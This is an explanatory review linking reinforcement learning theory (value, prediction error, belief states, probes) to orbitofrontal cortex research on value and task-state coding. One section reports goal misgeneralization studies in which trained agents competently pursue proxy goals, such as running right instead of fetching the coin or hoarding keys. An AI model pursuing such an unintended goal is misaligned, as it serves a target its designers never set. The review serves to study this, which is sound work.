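# Locating goal and task-state representations inside deep reinforcement learning agents

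## Hidden task states, value estimates and learned goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the *agent*, learns from reward how to act. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a game screen or a sensor reading, and chooses an action. Its environment then returns a new observation and a number, the *reward*. The agent is not told which action was right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as the difference from supervised learning, where the training data include the correct answers. A reinforcement learner has to try actions and work out from the rewards which ones worked. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network learns to choose the actions, and it forms its own internal representations during training instead of getting them from a designer.

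When an agent learns its own representations, its designer does not know which facts it keeps track of or what it has come to pursue. Future reward often depends on facts about the current situation that the present observation does not show, such as whether a door is locked when locked and unlocked doors look the same. Such a fact is called a *hidden task state*. It also matters what the agent pursues, because an agent can earn full reward in training for reasons that stop holding elsewhere.

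Animals also have to cope with hidden task states. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), a region of the frontal lobe above the eyes, carries signals about expected outcomes and the state of a task. One theory holds that it maps the task states an animal cannot see. Neuroscientists have tested this theory with recordings and lesions, so the OFC provides an example to compare with artificial agents.

### Reward, value and prediction error

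An agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is its rule for choosing actions. A good policy looks past the next reward. What it should maximize is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, the return is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates discounting with an example. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, and this small difference is the agent's only incentive to hurry. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, which is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 when $\gamma = 0.999$.

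The *value* of a situation $s$ is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, G_t \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

A *value estimate* is the agent's guess at this number. The agent never sees the true value, but it can check the guess one step later, because the return obeys $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. The gap between the old guess and the slightly better informed one is the *prediction error*:

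$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose an agent in a maze values its present position at 0.5. It turns a corner, receives no reward, and reaches a position it values at 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the prediction error is $0 + 0.72 - 0.5 = 0.22$. The positive error means things are going better than expected, so the learning rule raises the value of the earlier position by a fraction of that error. Over many steps, these updates carry value backward from rewards to the situations that lead to them. Botvinick and colleagues call the match between prediction errors and the activity of dopamine neurons the theory's most famous success in neuroscience.

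Deep agents use these quantities in two main ways. In the first, value estimates do all the work. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on the raw pixels of Atari video games to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and playing as well as possible from then on. Their *deep Q-network* (DQN) has one output for each legal action, and apart from some random moves for exploration the agent takes the action with the highest output. Training shrinks the square of a prediction error,

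$$\left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)^2$$

where $s'$ is the situation that follows. With one design for all seven games, the network beat earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. A DQN has no separate policy. Any change that reorders its value estimates changes what it does.

In the second family, the *policy-gradient* methods, a network outputs the probabilities of actions directly. Training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. To supply the expectation, these methods usually train a value estimate, called the *critic*, alongside the policy, called the *actor*. The most relevant variant here is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) designed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to stop any single round of training from moving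 the policy too far. With the paper's example setting, if an action worked out better than expected and had a probability of 0.30 before the round, raising its probability above 0.36 brings no further gain in the training objective. PPO calculates how well an action worked out as a weighted sum of the critic's prediction errors over the following steps.

Actor-critic agents are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the actor and critic often share early layers and are then trained on one combined objective, so a variable found in a shared layer may contribute to the policy, the value estimate, both or neither. Second, the critic plays no part in choosing actions after training, so evidence that it assigns high value to the wrong thing is at best indirect evidence that the actor pursues the wrong thing, and vice versa.

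### Hidden task states and beliefs

Mnih and colleagues already had to deal with hidden states. Their agent saw the screen but not the game emulator's internal state, and many different emulator states produce the same screen. A single frame of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. They therefore gave the network the last four frames at once. This is enough to show the ball's direction, but four frames cover too little time to include a key the agent saw a minute ago.

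At each step, a *recurrent network* combines the new input $x_t$ with its own activations from the step before, $h_t = u(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, so the activations can carry information forward over any number of steps. This also gives the agent a second, faster way to adapt, because its activations change at every step while training changes its weights slowly. Botvinick and colleagues describe recurrent agents that trained on a family of related choice tasks and could then adjust to a new task of the same kind with their weights frozen. Anything such an agent has learned about the new task must be stored in its activations, which researchers can inspect.

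What should an ideal agent carry forward? The theory has an exact answer, the *belief state*: the probability of each possible hidden state, given everything observed so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set out the definition and the update rule. Let $b(s)$ be the current probability of hidden state $s$. The agent takes action $a$ and observes $o'$. If $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the state changes from $s$ to $s'$, and $O(o' \mid s')$ the chance of seeing $o'$ in state $s'$, then for a finite set of states Bayes' rule gives

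$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o' \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o' \mid s'') \sum_s T(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}$$

The inner sum moves the old belief forward in time to account for possible changes in the state. The factor $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For a known task, the belief is a *sufficient statistic*. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same best achievable return, so an agent can discard the history and keep only the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues also point out that the belief update resembles a recurrent network's update, since both combine a running summary with one action and one observation to produce a new summary. This makes it plausible that a recurrent network trained to predict return would learn to compute something like a belief.

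It is plausible but not certain that trained networks hold beliefs. The exact update requires the probabilities $T$ and $O$, which an agent trained by reward alone is never given, and the calculation becomes intractable in large environments. Sufficiency shows that an agent needs nothing beyond the belief, but a network may store less, perhaps only a tally of recent rewards, or use a shortcut that happens to work on the training tasks. Experiments are needed to settle the question, and a small example shows why they require some care.

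### Two levers

An agent can pull a left or a right lever. One gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. After each pull, the levers swap roles with probability 0.1, and the agent cannot see the swap. The hidden task state is which lever is currently more likely to give a reward.

Consider first an agent that infers this state. It starts with no idea, so its belief that the left lever is good is 0.5. It pulls left and gets a reward. Bayes' rule gives

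$$P(\text{left good} \mid \text{reward}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8$$

Before the next pull the levers may have swapped. The left lever is now good if it was good and stayed put, or if it was bad and the swap happened: $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. (The general formula takes the two steps in the other order; that only changes where in the cycle one starts.) From this belief the agent can work out the chance that each lever pays on the next pull:

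$$\text{left: } 0.74 \times 0.8 + 0.26 \times 0.2 = 0.644 \qquad \text{right: } 0.74 \times 0.2 + 0.26 \times 0.8 = 0.356$$

A simple trial-and-error learner that does not represent a hidden state keeps one value per lever. Both values start at 0.5, and after each pull the learner moves the pulled lever's value by 0.3 times the prediction error. One reward on the left lever raises its value to $0.5 + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.65$. The right lever's value stays at 0.5 because the learner has not pulled it.

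The two agents differ by 0.144 on the right lever but only 0.006 on the left, a gap no realistic measurement would detect. The value of the option that the agent did not try is therefore the one that distinguishes them. The table continues the example along two paths.

| What has happened | Inferring agent: left | Inferring agent: right | Trial-and-error learner: left | Trial-and-error learner: right |
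|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One reward on the left | 0.644 | 0.356 | 0.650 | 0.500 |
| One reward on the left, then a pull on the left that pays nothing | 0.460 | 0.540 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| Five rewards in a row on the left | 0.723 | 0.277 | 0.916 | 0.500 |

The third row shows that choices alone can't always distinguish the two agents. After a win and a loss on the left lever, both agents rate the right lever higher and would switch to it, but for different reasons. Only their value estimates differ, and again mostly for the untried lever.

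The inferring agent's two values always add up to 1 because both depend on a single belief. Its value for the left lever never rises much above 0.72, however long the winning streak, because a swap may have happened since the last pull. The simple learner's value has no such ceiling and drifts toward 1. A long streak would therefore also separate the two agents' values for the chosen lever, although the size of the gap depends on the learning rate, which an experimenter usually has to estimate.

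The untried lever is a good but imperfect test. A drop in its value shows that the agent treats the two levers as linked, but not that the link is a belief about a hidden state. *Striatal dysfunction during reversal learning in unmedicated schizophrenia patients* compares a learner that updates only the chosen option with a "double update" learner that changes both values on every trial. If a double-update learner treats a win on the left as a loss on the right, it lowers the right lever's value from 0.5 to 0.35, almost exactly the value inference gives, without computing the probability of any hidden state. Showing that the agent holds such a belief requires further evidence, such as the ceiling after a long streak.

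*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) reports a version of this test in mice. Each mouse chose left or right, and the choice usually led to one of two reward ports, up or down. In most blocks of trials, one port gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. Of several strategies fitted to the choices of 18 mice, one that inferred the hidden state and one that valued the ports separately reproduced the choices about equally well. Behavior alone could not distinguish these two strategies, but dopamine recordings could. After a reward at one port, the dopamine response was weaker if the next trial led to the *other* port, which is predicted by hidden-state inference but not by separate valuation.

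The drop alone would also fit a double-update rule, but another experiment in the same study makes one version of that rule unlikely. If dopamine carried the prediction error that changed both values, switching dopamine neurons on or off at the moment of the outcome should have altered the next choice. It had no effect, although the same manipulations changed behavior in control tests. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues conclude that reward influenced the next choice by giving the mouse information about the state of the world. Artificial agents can also use reward as both evidence and reinforcement, but a trained network with frozen weights can use it only as evidence.

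### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Training can produce surprises in an agent's goals as well as in how it represents its situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning of what they call *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They contrast this with an ordinary capability failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. Their conference slides illustrate capability failure with an agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast.

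Most of the experiments use Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates a new level for each episode. The agents trained with PPO, typically on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so they could not succeed by memorizing routes. In each experiment, the training levels contained a regularity that the designers of a real system might easily overlook, and that regularity did not hold in the test levels.

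In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters placed it randomly, the agent ran and jumped as skillfully as before but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It had learned something closer to "go right" than "get the coin". This is a *proxy goal*, one that earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. The agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see coins would have, so the coin still had some influence on its behavior. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

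In the first of two maze experiments, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the upper right corner. A little variation in training had quickly fixed the problem in CoinRun, but here the agent kept using location as a guide until the experimenters scattered the cheese over quite a large region around the corner. Later work has examined the internals of an agent of this type and edited its activations. In the second maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position, and the test offered a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. The training reward was consistent with either preference, so this is the mildest of the failures, and whether it is a failure at all depends on what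 the designer wanted.

In the last game, keys and chests, the agent learned to pursue keys for their own sake, though they were only a means to reward. It earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless and the detour lowered its discounted return. It sometimes got stuck trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Unlike the learned goals in the other games, collecting keys never matched the reward perfectly. It was close to the reward and happened more often, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that this frequency helped the agent learn it.

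Training does not correct such mistakes in CoinRun when the coin is at the end of every training level, because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" then give the same reward in every situation the agent meets. The two goals therefore produce the same returns, values and prediction errors, so the training signal favors neither, and the network learns whichever is easier to learn. The actor and the critic can learn different goals, and in CoinRun they did.

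Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test to distinguish the two kinds of failure. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. Under this test, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low but the goal-directed account explains its path better. They tried the test on simulated paths in a small grid world, scoring each account by its negative log probability, where lower means more probable. Paths that headed for the old goal location scored 14.1 as goal-directed and 30 as arbitrary. Paths from a policy that had merely lost its way scored 72 as goal-directed and 69 as arbitrary. The test works in this grid world, but they concede that the calculations soon become intractable in larger environments.

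The definition is entirely behavioral, so it can only be applied once someone has built a situation in which the intended goal and the proxy lead to different behavior. Even then, the behavior may fit several proxies. An agent that runs to the end of the level may be heading right, or it may be heading for the tall wall that stood beside every coin during training. If the network represents the goal in a recognizable form, inspecting the network might reveal a wrong goal before the agent leaves its training levels.

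### Task states are not goals

A task state is the situation the agent is in, and a goal is what the agent steers toward. Locating one's representation in a network does not locate the other's.

Suppose two agents both have a belief of 0.74 that the left lever is good. The agent trained with payouts as reward pulls left, while the one trained with payouts as a penalty pulls right. A researcher who decoded the belief from both networks would find the same value in each and couldn't tell from it which lever either agent would pull. A representation of the coin's position would also leave the coin agent's goal unclear. Its network has no memory and sees one frame at a time, but the coin is visible on the screen. Finding the coin's position in the network's activations would show that the network registers the coin, but not that the agent's goal is to reach it, and the agent's behavior indicates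 that this mostly isn't its goal.

The word "goal" can also mean a place, which blurs the distinction between goals and task states. In the maze, the position of the cheese is a task state (a visible one, in this case) because it is a fact about the situation. The tendency to go to the cheese would be a goal. A network could represent the cheese's position perfectly without having that tendency.

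Value estimates are worth studying because they depend on both the agent's situation and what it has learned to treat as reward. An estimate should therefore change when a hidden task state changes, and the direction of the change should reflect the learned goal. But on the training levels, a critic that values reaching the coin and one that values reaching the wall produce identical estimates. They can differ only in situations where the coin and the wall are in different places.

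### Decodable and used

The standard tool for finding a variable inside a network is the *linear probe*. A researcher records the network's activations $h$ in many situations, labels each situation with the variable of interest, and fits a linear rule, $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + c$, to predict the label. If the rule works on situations it was not fitted to, the variable is *decodable*. The variable is *used* if changing its representation changes the network's output as predicted. Showing this requires *activation editing*, which means changing or replacing activations during a run and observing the effect. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that probing studies have found many kinds of information in networks, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. In the lever example, the trial-and-error learner's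 two values rise and fall with the rewards, which depend on the hidden state. A probe fitted to those values would predict the good lever well above chance, even though the learner has no belief about which lever is good.

Experiments have found gaps between the information a probe can decode from a network and the information the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision network that counts objects in an image. They copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the answer moved toward the count in the first image. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the image patches that contained objects with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same patches, yet replacing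 their activations could change the answer. The study shows that mismatches occur in both directions, but it used one small network and artificial images, so it provides little evidence of how common they are. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for individual features, which are components that researchers can extract from a network's activations. Removing features that mattered to both a probe and the model's own output changed that output far more than removing features that mattered only to the probe.

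Huang and Chang point out that editing is limited too, because an edit can show that some activations influence the answer without showing what they represent. Almost any disturbance that is rough enough will change something, which is why the definition of "used" requires the predicted change. For the levers, pushing the represented belief toward "right is good" should lower the value of the left lever and raise the value of the right lever by the same amount.

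Neuroscientists use a similar pair of methods. They record from neurons while an animal performs a task to see what they can decode from the activity, and they damage or silence a brain region to test whether behavior depends on it. The second method is much less precise than editing one variable in a network, because it removes all of the region's functions at once.

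## What recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex show

Two accounts of the OFC have shaped much of the recording work. On the *value account*, the region computes what each option is worth on a single scale, so that unlike goods can be compared. On the *task-state account*, it represents the current state of the task, including the parts the animal has to remember or infer. Other regions, notably the basal ganglia, use this representation on the second account to learn and look up values.

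An animal that is fairly sure the left lever is good and one that is equally sure about the right lever will pull different levers but expect the same reward. Neurons that carried only the value of the chosen option would fire the same way in both cases, while neurons that carried the task state would fire differently. Real experiments rarely separate the two accounts this clearly, because a change of hidden state usually changes some value too.

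### Juice choices and the common scale

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad produced the best-known evidence for the value account, in an experiment described in Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006). Monkeys chose between juices in varying amounts, and their choices showed how much they valued one juice relative to another. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, for example, the experimenters can express the value of every offer in drops of apple. The activity of neurons in the OFC varied with this subjective value. It did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which movement the monkey had to make to get it.

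*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes three groups of orbitofrontal neurons. *Offer value* cells follow the value of one of the offered juices, *chosen value* cells follow the value of whichever juice the monkey picks, and *chosen juice* cells indicate which juice that is. Some neurons respond to an option the same way whatever the alternative. The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) connects this "menu-invariant" coding to consistent preferences. For example, if the value of steak stays the same next to salmon or lobster, a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon will also prefer lobster to salmon.

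A common scale should include costs as well as benefits, and the OFC signal does. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compares the cingulate region with the OFC in the same monkeys, using options that differed in both juice and the cost of the action needed to get it. Only OFC neurons encoded offer values that combined juice and action cost. Cingulate neurons encoded the monkey's upcoming eye movement, which OFC neurons did not.

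However, the scale changes with the range of values available. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the firing of offer value cells rises linearly with value, with a slope inversely proportional to that range. A four-drop offer takes such a cell to the top of its activity range when offers run from zero to four drops, but only halfway when they run from zero to eight. The monkeys' preferences did not change with the range, so something in the decision circuit must correct for the change in slope. People do not always make this correction. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024), in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe participants who learned one set of options worth 14 to 50 points and another worth 14 to 86. When they later chose across the sets, they went by an option's rank within its own set and earned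 fewer points than they could have.

The juice experiments are strong evidence that the OFC represents value, since the units of value come from each animal's own choices, but weaker evidence that it represents only value. Zhou, Gardner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rat Orbitofrontal Ensemble Activity Contains Multiplexed but Dissociable Representations of Value* that such studies typically train animals heavily and make everything except the value of the current trial irrelevant. Under those conditions, a region that represented whatever the task required would look like a value region.

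One way around this is to let animals learn something before any reward is involved. In sensory preconditioning, an animal first experiences one neutral cue followed by another, and only later learns that the second cue predicts a reward. Sadacca, Wied and colleagues recorded from rats in such a task in *Orbitofrontal neurons signal sensory associations underlying model-based inference*. The OFC neurons responded strongly to significance and reward predictions, but they also signaled the association between the two cues.

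### Sixteen task states in the human brain

Schuck, Cai and colleagues (2016), in *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, tested the task-state account directly in people. The analysis covers 27 participants, who viewed overlapping images of a face and a house in an MRI scanner. Each could be young or old (an old house was an old-fashioned building). Participants had to judge the age of one of the two, but the screen did not show which. They kept judging the same category for as long as its age stayed the same. When the age changed, they reported the new age and switched to the other category on the next trial. They then compared the age on each following trial with the age on the first trial after the switch.

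A trial might show an old face overlaid on a young house. A participant judging faces should answer "old", then switch to houses if the previous face was young or stay with faces if it was old. A participant judging houses should answer "young". To perform correctly, participants needed to know the current category and age, as well as the category and age on the previous trial. The previous category matters because right after a switch there is no earlier age to compare with. Each of these four facts has two possible values, which makes $2^4 = 16$ states, and each state can lead to exactly two others. Only the current age was visible. Participants had to remember the other three facts, and their error rate was only 2.3%.

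Functional MRI measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called *voxels*. Schuck and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the counterpart of a linear probe, on the pattern of activity across the OFC. It identified the correct state out of 16 in 12.2% of cases, against 6.25% by chance. They then replaced the facts about the previous trial in each state with facts from two trials back, which no longer mattered. Accuracy dropped to 8.1%, and the classifier found no information about the outdated facts. With the original 16 states, it could decode all three hidden facts but not the current age, which was visible. It could decode that same age one trial later, when participants had to remember it. Schuck and colleagues suggest that the current age may work more like an action than like part of the state, because it determines the response.

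Expected payment is an unlikely explanation, because a correct answer earned one cent in every state. Difficulty is more plausible, because trials right after a switch make different demands, and the OFC patterns fell into two clusters, switch trials and all others. But Schuck and colleagues could still decode all three hidden facts when they tested the classifier on each type of trial separately.

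But the signal was weak. In a version with eight states, accuracy for the individual hidden facts was between 52.9% and 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is enough to show that the information is present on average, but far too little to track one person's state from trial to trial.

Participants whose states were easier to decode made fewer errors ($r = -0.58$), although the small sample leaves a wide 95% confidence interval, from −0.84 to −0.02. Decoding accuracy averaged 11% over the five trials before an error and fell to 4.2% on the error trial. Participants also made fewer errors when switching categories if the OFC patterns for the two states were similar. The drop in decoding on error trials would be expected if the OFC represents the state a person has in mind, which may be the wrong one on those trials, but also if a lapse of attention leaves no clear state at all.

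### Odor sequences in rats

Recordings from rats have come closer to separating these two explanations. In Zhou and colleagues' 2019 task, a rat pokes its nose into a port, smells an odor, and decides whether to go to a well, which gives a drink after only some of the odors. Sixteen odors, here lettered A to P, come in four fixed sequences. A plus sign marks a trial on which going to the well earns a reward.

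| Sequence | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | A + | B − | E − | F + | G − | H + |
| 1b | C + | D − | E − | F + | G − | H + |
| 2a | I + | J − | M − | N + | O − | P + |
| 2b | K + | L − | M − | N − | O + | P + |

In sequences 1a and 1b, a rat can choose its response from the current odor alone. The correct responses to odors N and O switch between 2a and 2b. A rat that smells N has to know whether the sequence began with I or K, and the odor just before it, M, doesn't indicate which. Whether the rat is in 2a or 2b is therefore a hidden task state from position 3 onward.

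Zhou and colleagues recorded 1,078 OFC neurons from seven rats. After the researchers removed the signal for the current trial's reward, the remaining activity still distinguished 2a from 2b at positions 3, 4 and 5, where the rat needed information about the past. It did not distinguish 1a from 1b once the odors had become identical and the rat no longer needed that information.

The most informative trials are those in which a rat mistakenly went to the well for N in sequence 2b. A classifier trained on correct trials tended to assign these error trials to 2a. It often assigned the preceding trial, at odor M, to 2a as well, before the rat had made any mistake. The rats also began the error trials about as quickly as they normally did in 2a, where a reward was due. The activity therefore resembled that of the sequence the rat appeared to believe it was in, rather than simply becoming noisy.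 A belief state should behave this way, although the experiment did not test whether the activity also reflected how confident the rat was. The analysis covered only the sessions in which the classifier worked on correct trials.

In a follow-up, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (*Evolving schema representations in orbitofrontal ensembles during learning*, 2021) changed all the odors and looked for what stayed the same. Nine rats that had mastered the task learned five new problems, one after another. Each problem had 16 new odors in the arrangement shown in the table, and the rats trained on it for 15 to 23 days. With each problem they became faster at anticipating which trials would be rewarded, which suggests they were reusing the structure. Psychologists call such reusable knowledge a *schema*.

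The experimenters moved the electrodes between problems, so they could not compare the same neurons and used canonical correlation analysis instead. This method takes two sets of recordings with matching trials and finds a weighted sum of the activity in each set, chosen so that the two sums rise and fall together as closely as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way. A decoder fitted to the aligned activity from two problems could identify positions in two other problems, and did so better on the last day of training than on the first. The method can find some agreement between almost any two large datasets, so this result needs a control. When Zhou and colleagues scrambled the order of the trial types separately in each problem, decoding across problems became less accurate.

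Three features dominated the shared activity. The strongest was current value, meaning whether the current trial was rewarded. The others were odor overlap, meaning whether the odor belonged to one sequence or two, and an alternating pattern along the sequence. The neurons represented value similarly across problems almost from the start, and most of the change with learning was in the other two features. In one run of the analysis, agreement between problems on current value rose from 0.84 on the first day to 0.96 on the last, while agreement on odor overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.74 and on the alternating pattern from 0.24 to 0.68.

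The ensembles also lost some information across problems. 'a' and 'b' sequences became harder to tell apart from ensemble activity at positions 1 and 2, where the odors differ but the rat should do the same thing, and easier to tell apart at positions 4 to 6 of 2a and 2b, where the odors are the same but the history differs. A decoder fitted to one group of rats also worked on another group, so the format was similar across rats. Zhou and colleagues call the evidence correlative and concede that more efficient movements could account for some of the change, though the rats had practiced the basic movements beforehand.

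More recent recordings support the same conclusion. Maor, Atwell and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning*, gave rats odor problems with identical external information but different reward rules. OFC activity came to follow the rule, and a representation of the earlier rule persisted while the rats learned the new one.

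### One population, two codes

If value and task state are both present, it may seem that some neurons should carry one and some the other. Many OFC neurons instead respond to combinations of variables, a property known as *mixed selectivity*. A pair of imaginary neurons shows why this need not confuse the rest of the brain. Let $v$ be the value of the current option and let $s$ be $+1$ in one task state and $-1$ in the other. Measured relative to a baseline, the neurons fire at

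$$n_1 = v + s \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_2 = v - s$$

An increase in $n_1$ could reflect a better option or a different state, so neither neuron alone can distinguish the two. But the sum $n_1 + n_2 = 2v$ depends only on value, and the difference $n_1 - n_2 = 2s$ depends only on state. Another brain region could obtain either variable by weighting the same two inputs differently. Value and state lie along perpendicular directions in the space of possible activity patterns.

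The rat recordings fit this picture. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues reduced the activity of the neurons they recorded to 151 weighted sums, chosen so that the leading ones separated rewarded from unrewarded trials as well as possible. The first sum separated them perfectly. The other 150 carried no information about the current reward, which the method nearly guarantees because, with only two labels, it puts the whole average difference into one sum. The more important result is that those 150 sums still distinguished positions in the sequences.

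In monkeys choosing between juices of different flavor and probability, most OFC neurons responded to both variables, a property called mixed selectivity, while the population's activity encoded the two along nearly perpendicular directions. The 2024 review by Moneta and colleagues cites this result but adds that mixed selectivity occurs throughout the frontal cortex. Mixed selectivity therefore helps explain how the OFC can carry both codes, but does not distinguish it from other frontal regions.

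Two codes can also share a region without being related. Moneta, Garvert and colleagues (2023) looked for a connection between task-state and value codes in *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals*. Their 35 participants learned that each of four colors and four directions of motion was worth 10, 30, 50 or 70 points. They then chose between two clouds of colored, moving dots. Before the clouds appeared, a cue told them whether color or motion would count on that trial. They therefore had to remember the task state, or context, briefly but did not have to infer it.

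Moneta and colleagues deliberately biased their analysis toward value. They selected voxels in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the medial OFC, solely because the voxels' activity rose with expected value. A classifier could still decode from these voxels whether color or motion was relevant, although the two contexts had the same average value. It also succeeded on trials where both clouds had color and motion, so it was not just detecting which kind of feature was on the screen. Value was harder to decode than one might expect from voxels chosen for it. The classifier identified the correct value out of three in 35% of trials, a small but statistically reliable improvement over the 33% expected by chance.

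On trials where the context classifier gave more probability to the correct context, the value classifier gave more to the correct value. This could mean that the state helps to select the value, but a simpler possibility is that some trials had cleaner signals, which would help both classifiers. The voxels also carried the value that would have been at stake in the *other* context. The higher this irrelevant value, the weaker the relevant value signal, and a strong context signal reduced the competition between the two. This pattern is harder to explain by differences in signal quality. Behavior showed a similar conflict, with participants responding more slowly when the irrelevant feature favored the other cloud, especially when that feature was worth a lot.

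These irrelevant values are a problem for the task-state account. If anything the OFC carries can count as part of a state, no recording could contradict the account. Schuck and colleagues recognized this problem in 2016 and added the restriction that the OFC should encode only what the task requires. Their own data fit the restriction, since they could not decode the outdated facts. But in the 2023 study the OFC carried the irrelevant values even though participants had no use for them, and Zhou and colleagues found in 2019 that rat OFC distinguished the opening odors of 1a and 1b even though the difference did not affect what the rat should do. The restriction seems to describe a tendency rather than a rule.

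### State-dependent values in monkeys

Elston and Wallis (2025), in *Context-dependent decision-making in the primate hippocampal–prefrontal circuit*, tested both accounts by recording from single neurons. Two monkeys saw a cue for state A or state B. The cue disappeared, and one or two pictures appeared. In state A, choosing a picture of a lollipop earned four drops of juice and a picture of a postbox earned one. In state B, the amounts were reversed. The state changed unpredictably from trial to trial, so the monkeys could not succeed by repeating what had just worked. They chose the better picture on 93% to 98% of trials.

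Elston and Wallis recorded simultaneously from the OFC and the hippocampus, a region best known for memory and for its map of physical space. During the cue, hippocampal neurons were more likely than OFC neurons to encode the state. When the pictures appeared, OFC neurons were more likely to encode it. Hippocampal neurons tended to respond to value in the same way in both states, whereas many OFC neurons responded to value in only one state.

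Elston and Wallis compared whole populations by measuring how far they had to rotate the pattern for values in state B to line it up with the pattern for state A. At 0 degrees the two codes would be the same, and at 90 degrees they would have nothing in common. The rotation was 34 degrees in the hippocampus and 77 degrees in the OFC. If each code is treated as a single direction, a linear probe fitted to OFC values in state A would register only $\cos 77° \approx 0.22$ of a change in value in state B, compared with 0.83 in the hippocampus. Anyone who probes a network for value in just one task state could therefore wrongly conclude that it has no value signal in another.

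Elston and Wallis interpret the result as evidence against the strict forms of both accounts. The OFC had no single value code that held across states, which a common currency would require. It also carried little information about the state during the cue, when a map of the task should already have been in use. They propose that the hippocampus identifies the state and the OFC uses it to produce suitable values. They argue that earlier studies found menu-invariant neurons because those tasks never gave the same option conflicting values in different states.

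Perpendicular codes rule out one shared direction for value, but they don't rule out a common currency, because another region could still recover a common scale by adding them. For example, one neuron might fire in proportion to value in state A and be silent in state B, while another does the opposite. A decoder fitted in state A would rely entirely on the first neuron and fail in state B, but the sum of the two neurons' activity would give the value in either state.

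Rats and monkeys seem to differ here. In the odor task, rat OFC activity reflected the position in the sequence even before the odor arrived, whereas Elston and Wallis note that single neurons in monkey OFC consistently carry little such information. But the tasks also differed. The rats had to remember a sequence over several trials, while the monkeys received a new cue on every trial. The role of the hippocampus is also unsettled. *Context-dependent decision-making* infers from the timing of rhythmic activity that the monkey hippocampus sends the state to the OFC. *Hippocampal output suppresses orbitofrontal cortex schema cell formation* reports that, in a small experiment on rats, silencing hippocampal output made OFC neurons acquire the common structure of odor problems more readily.

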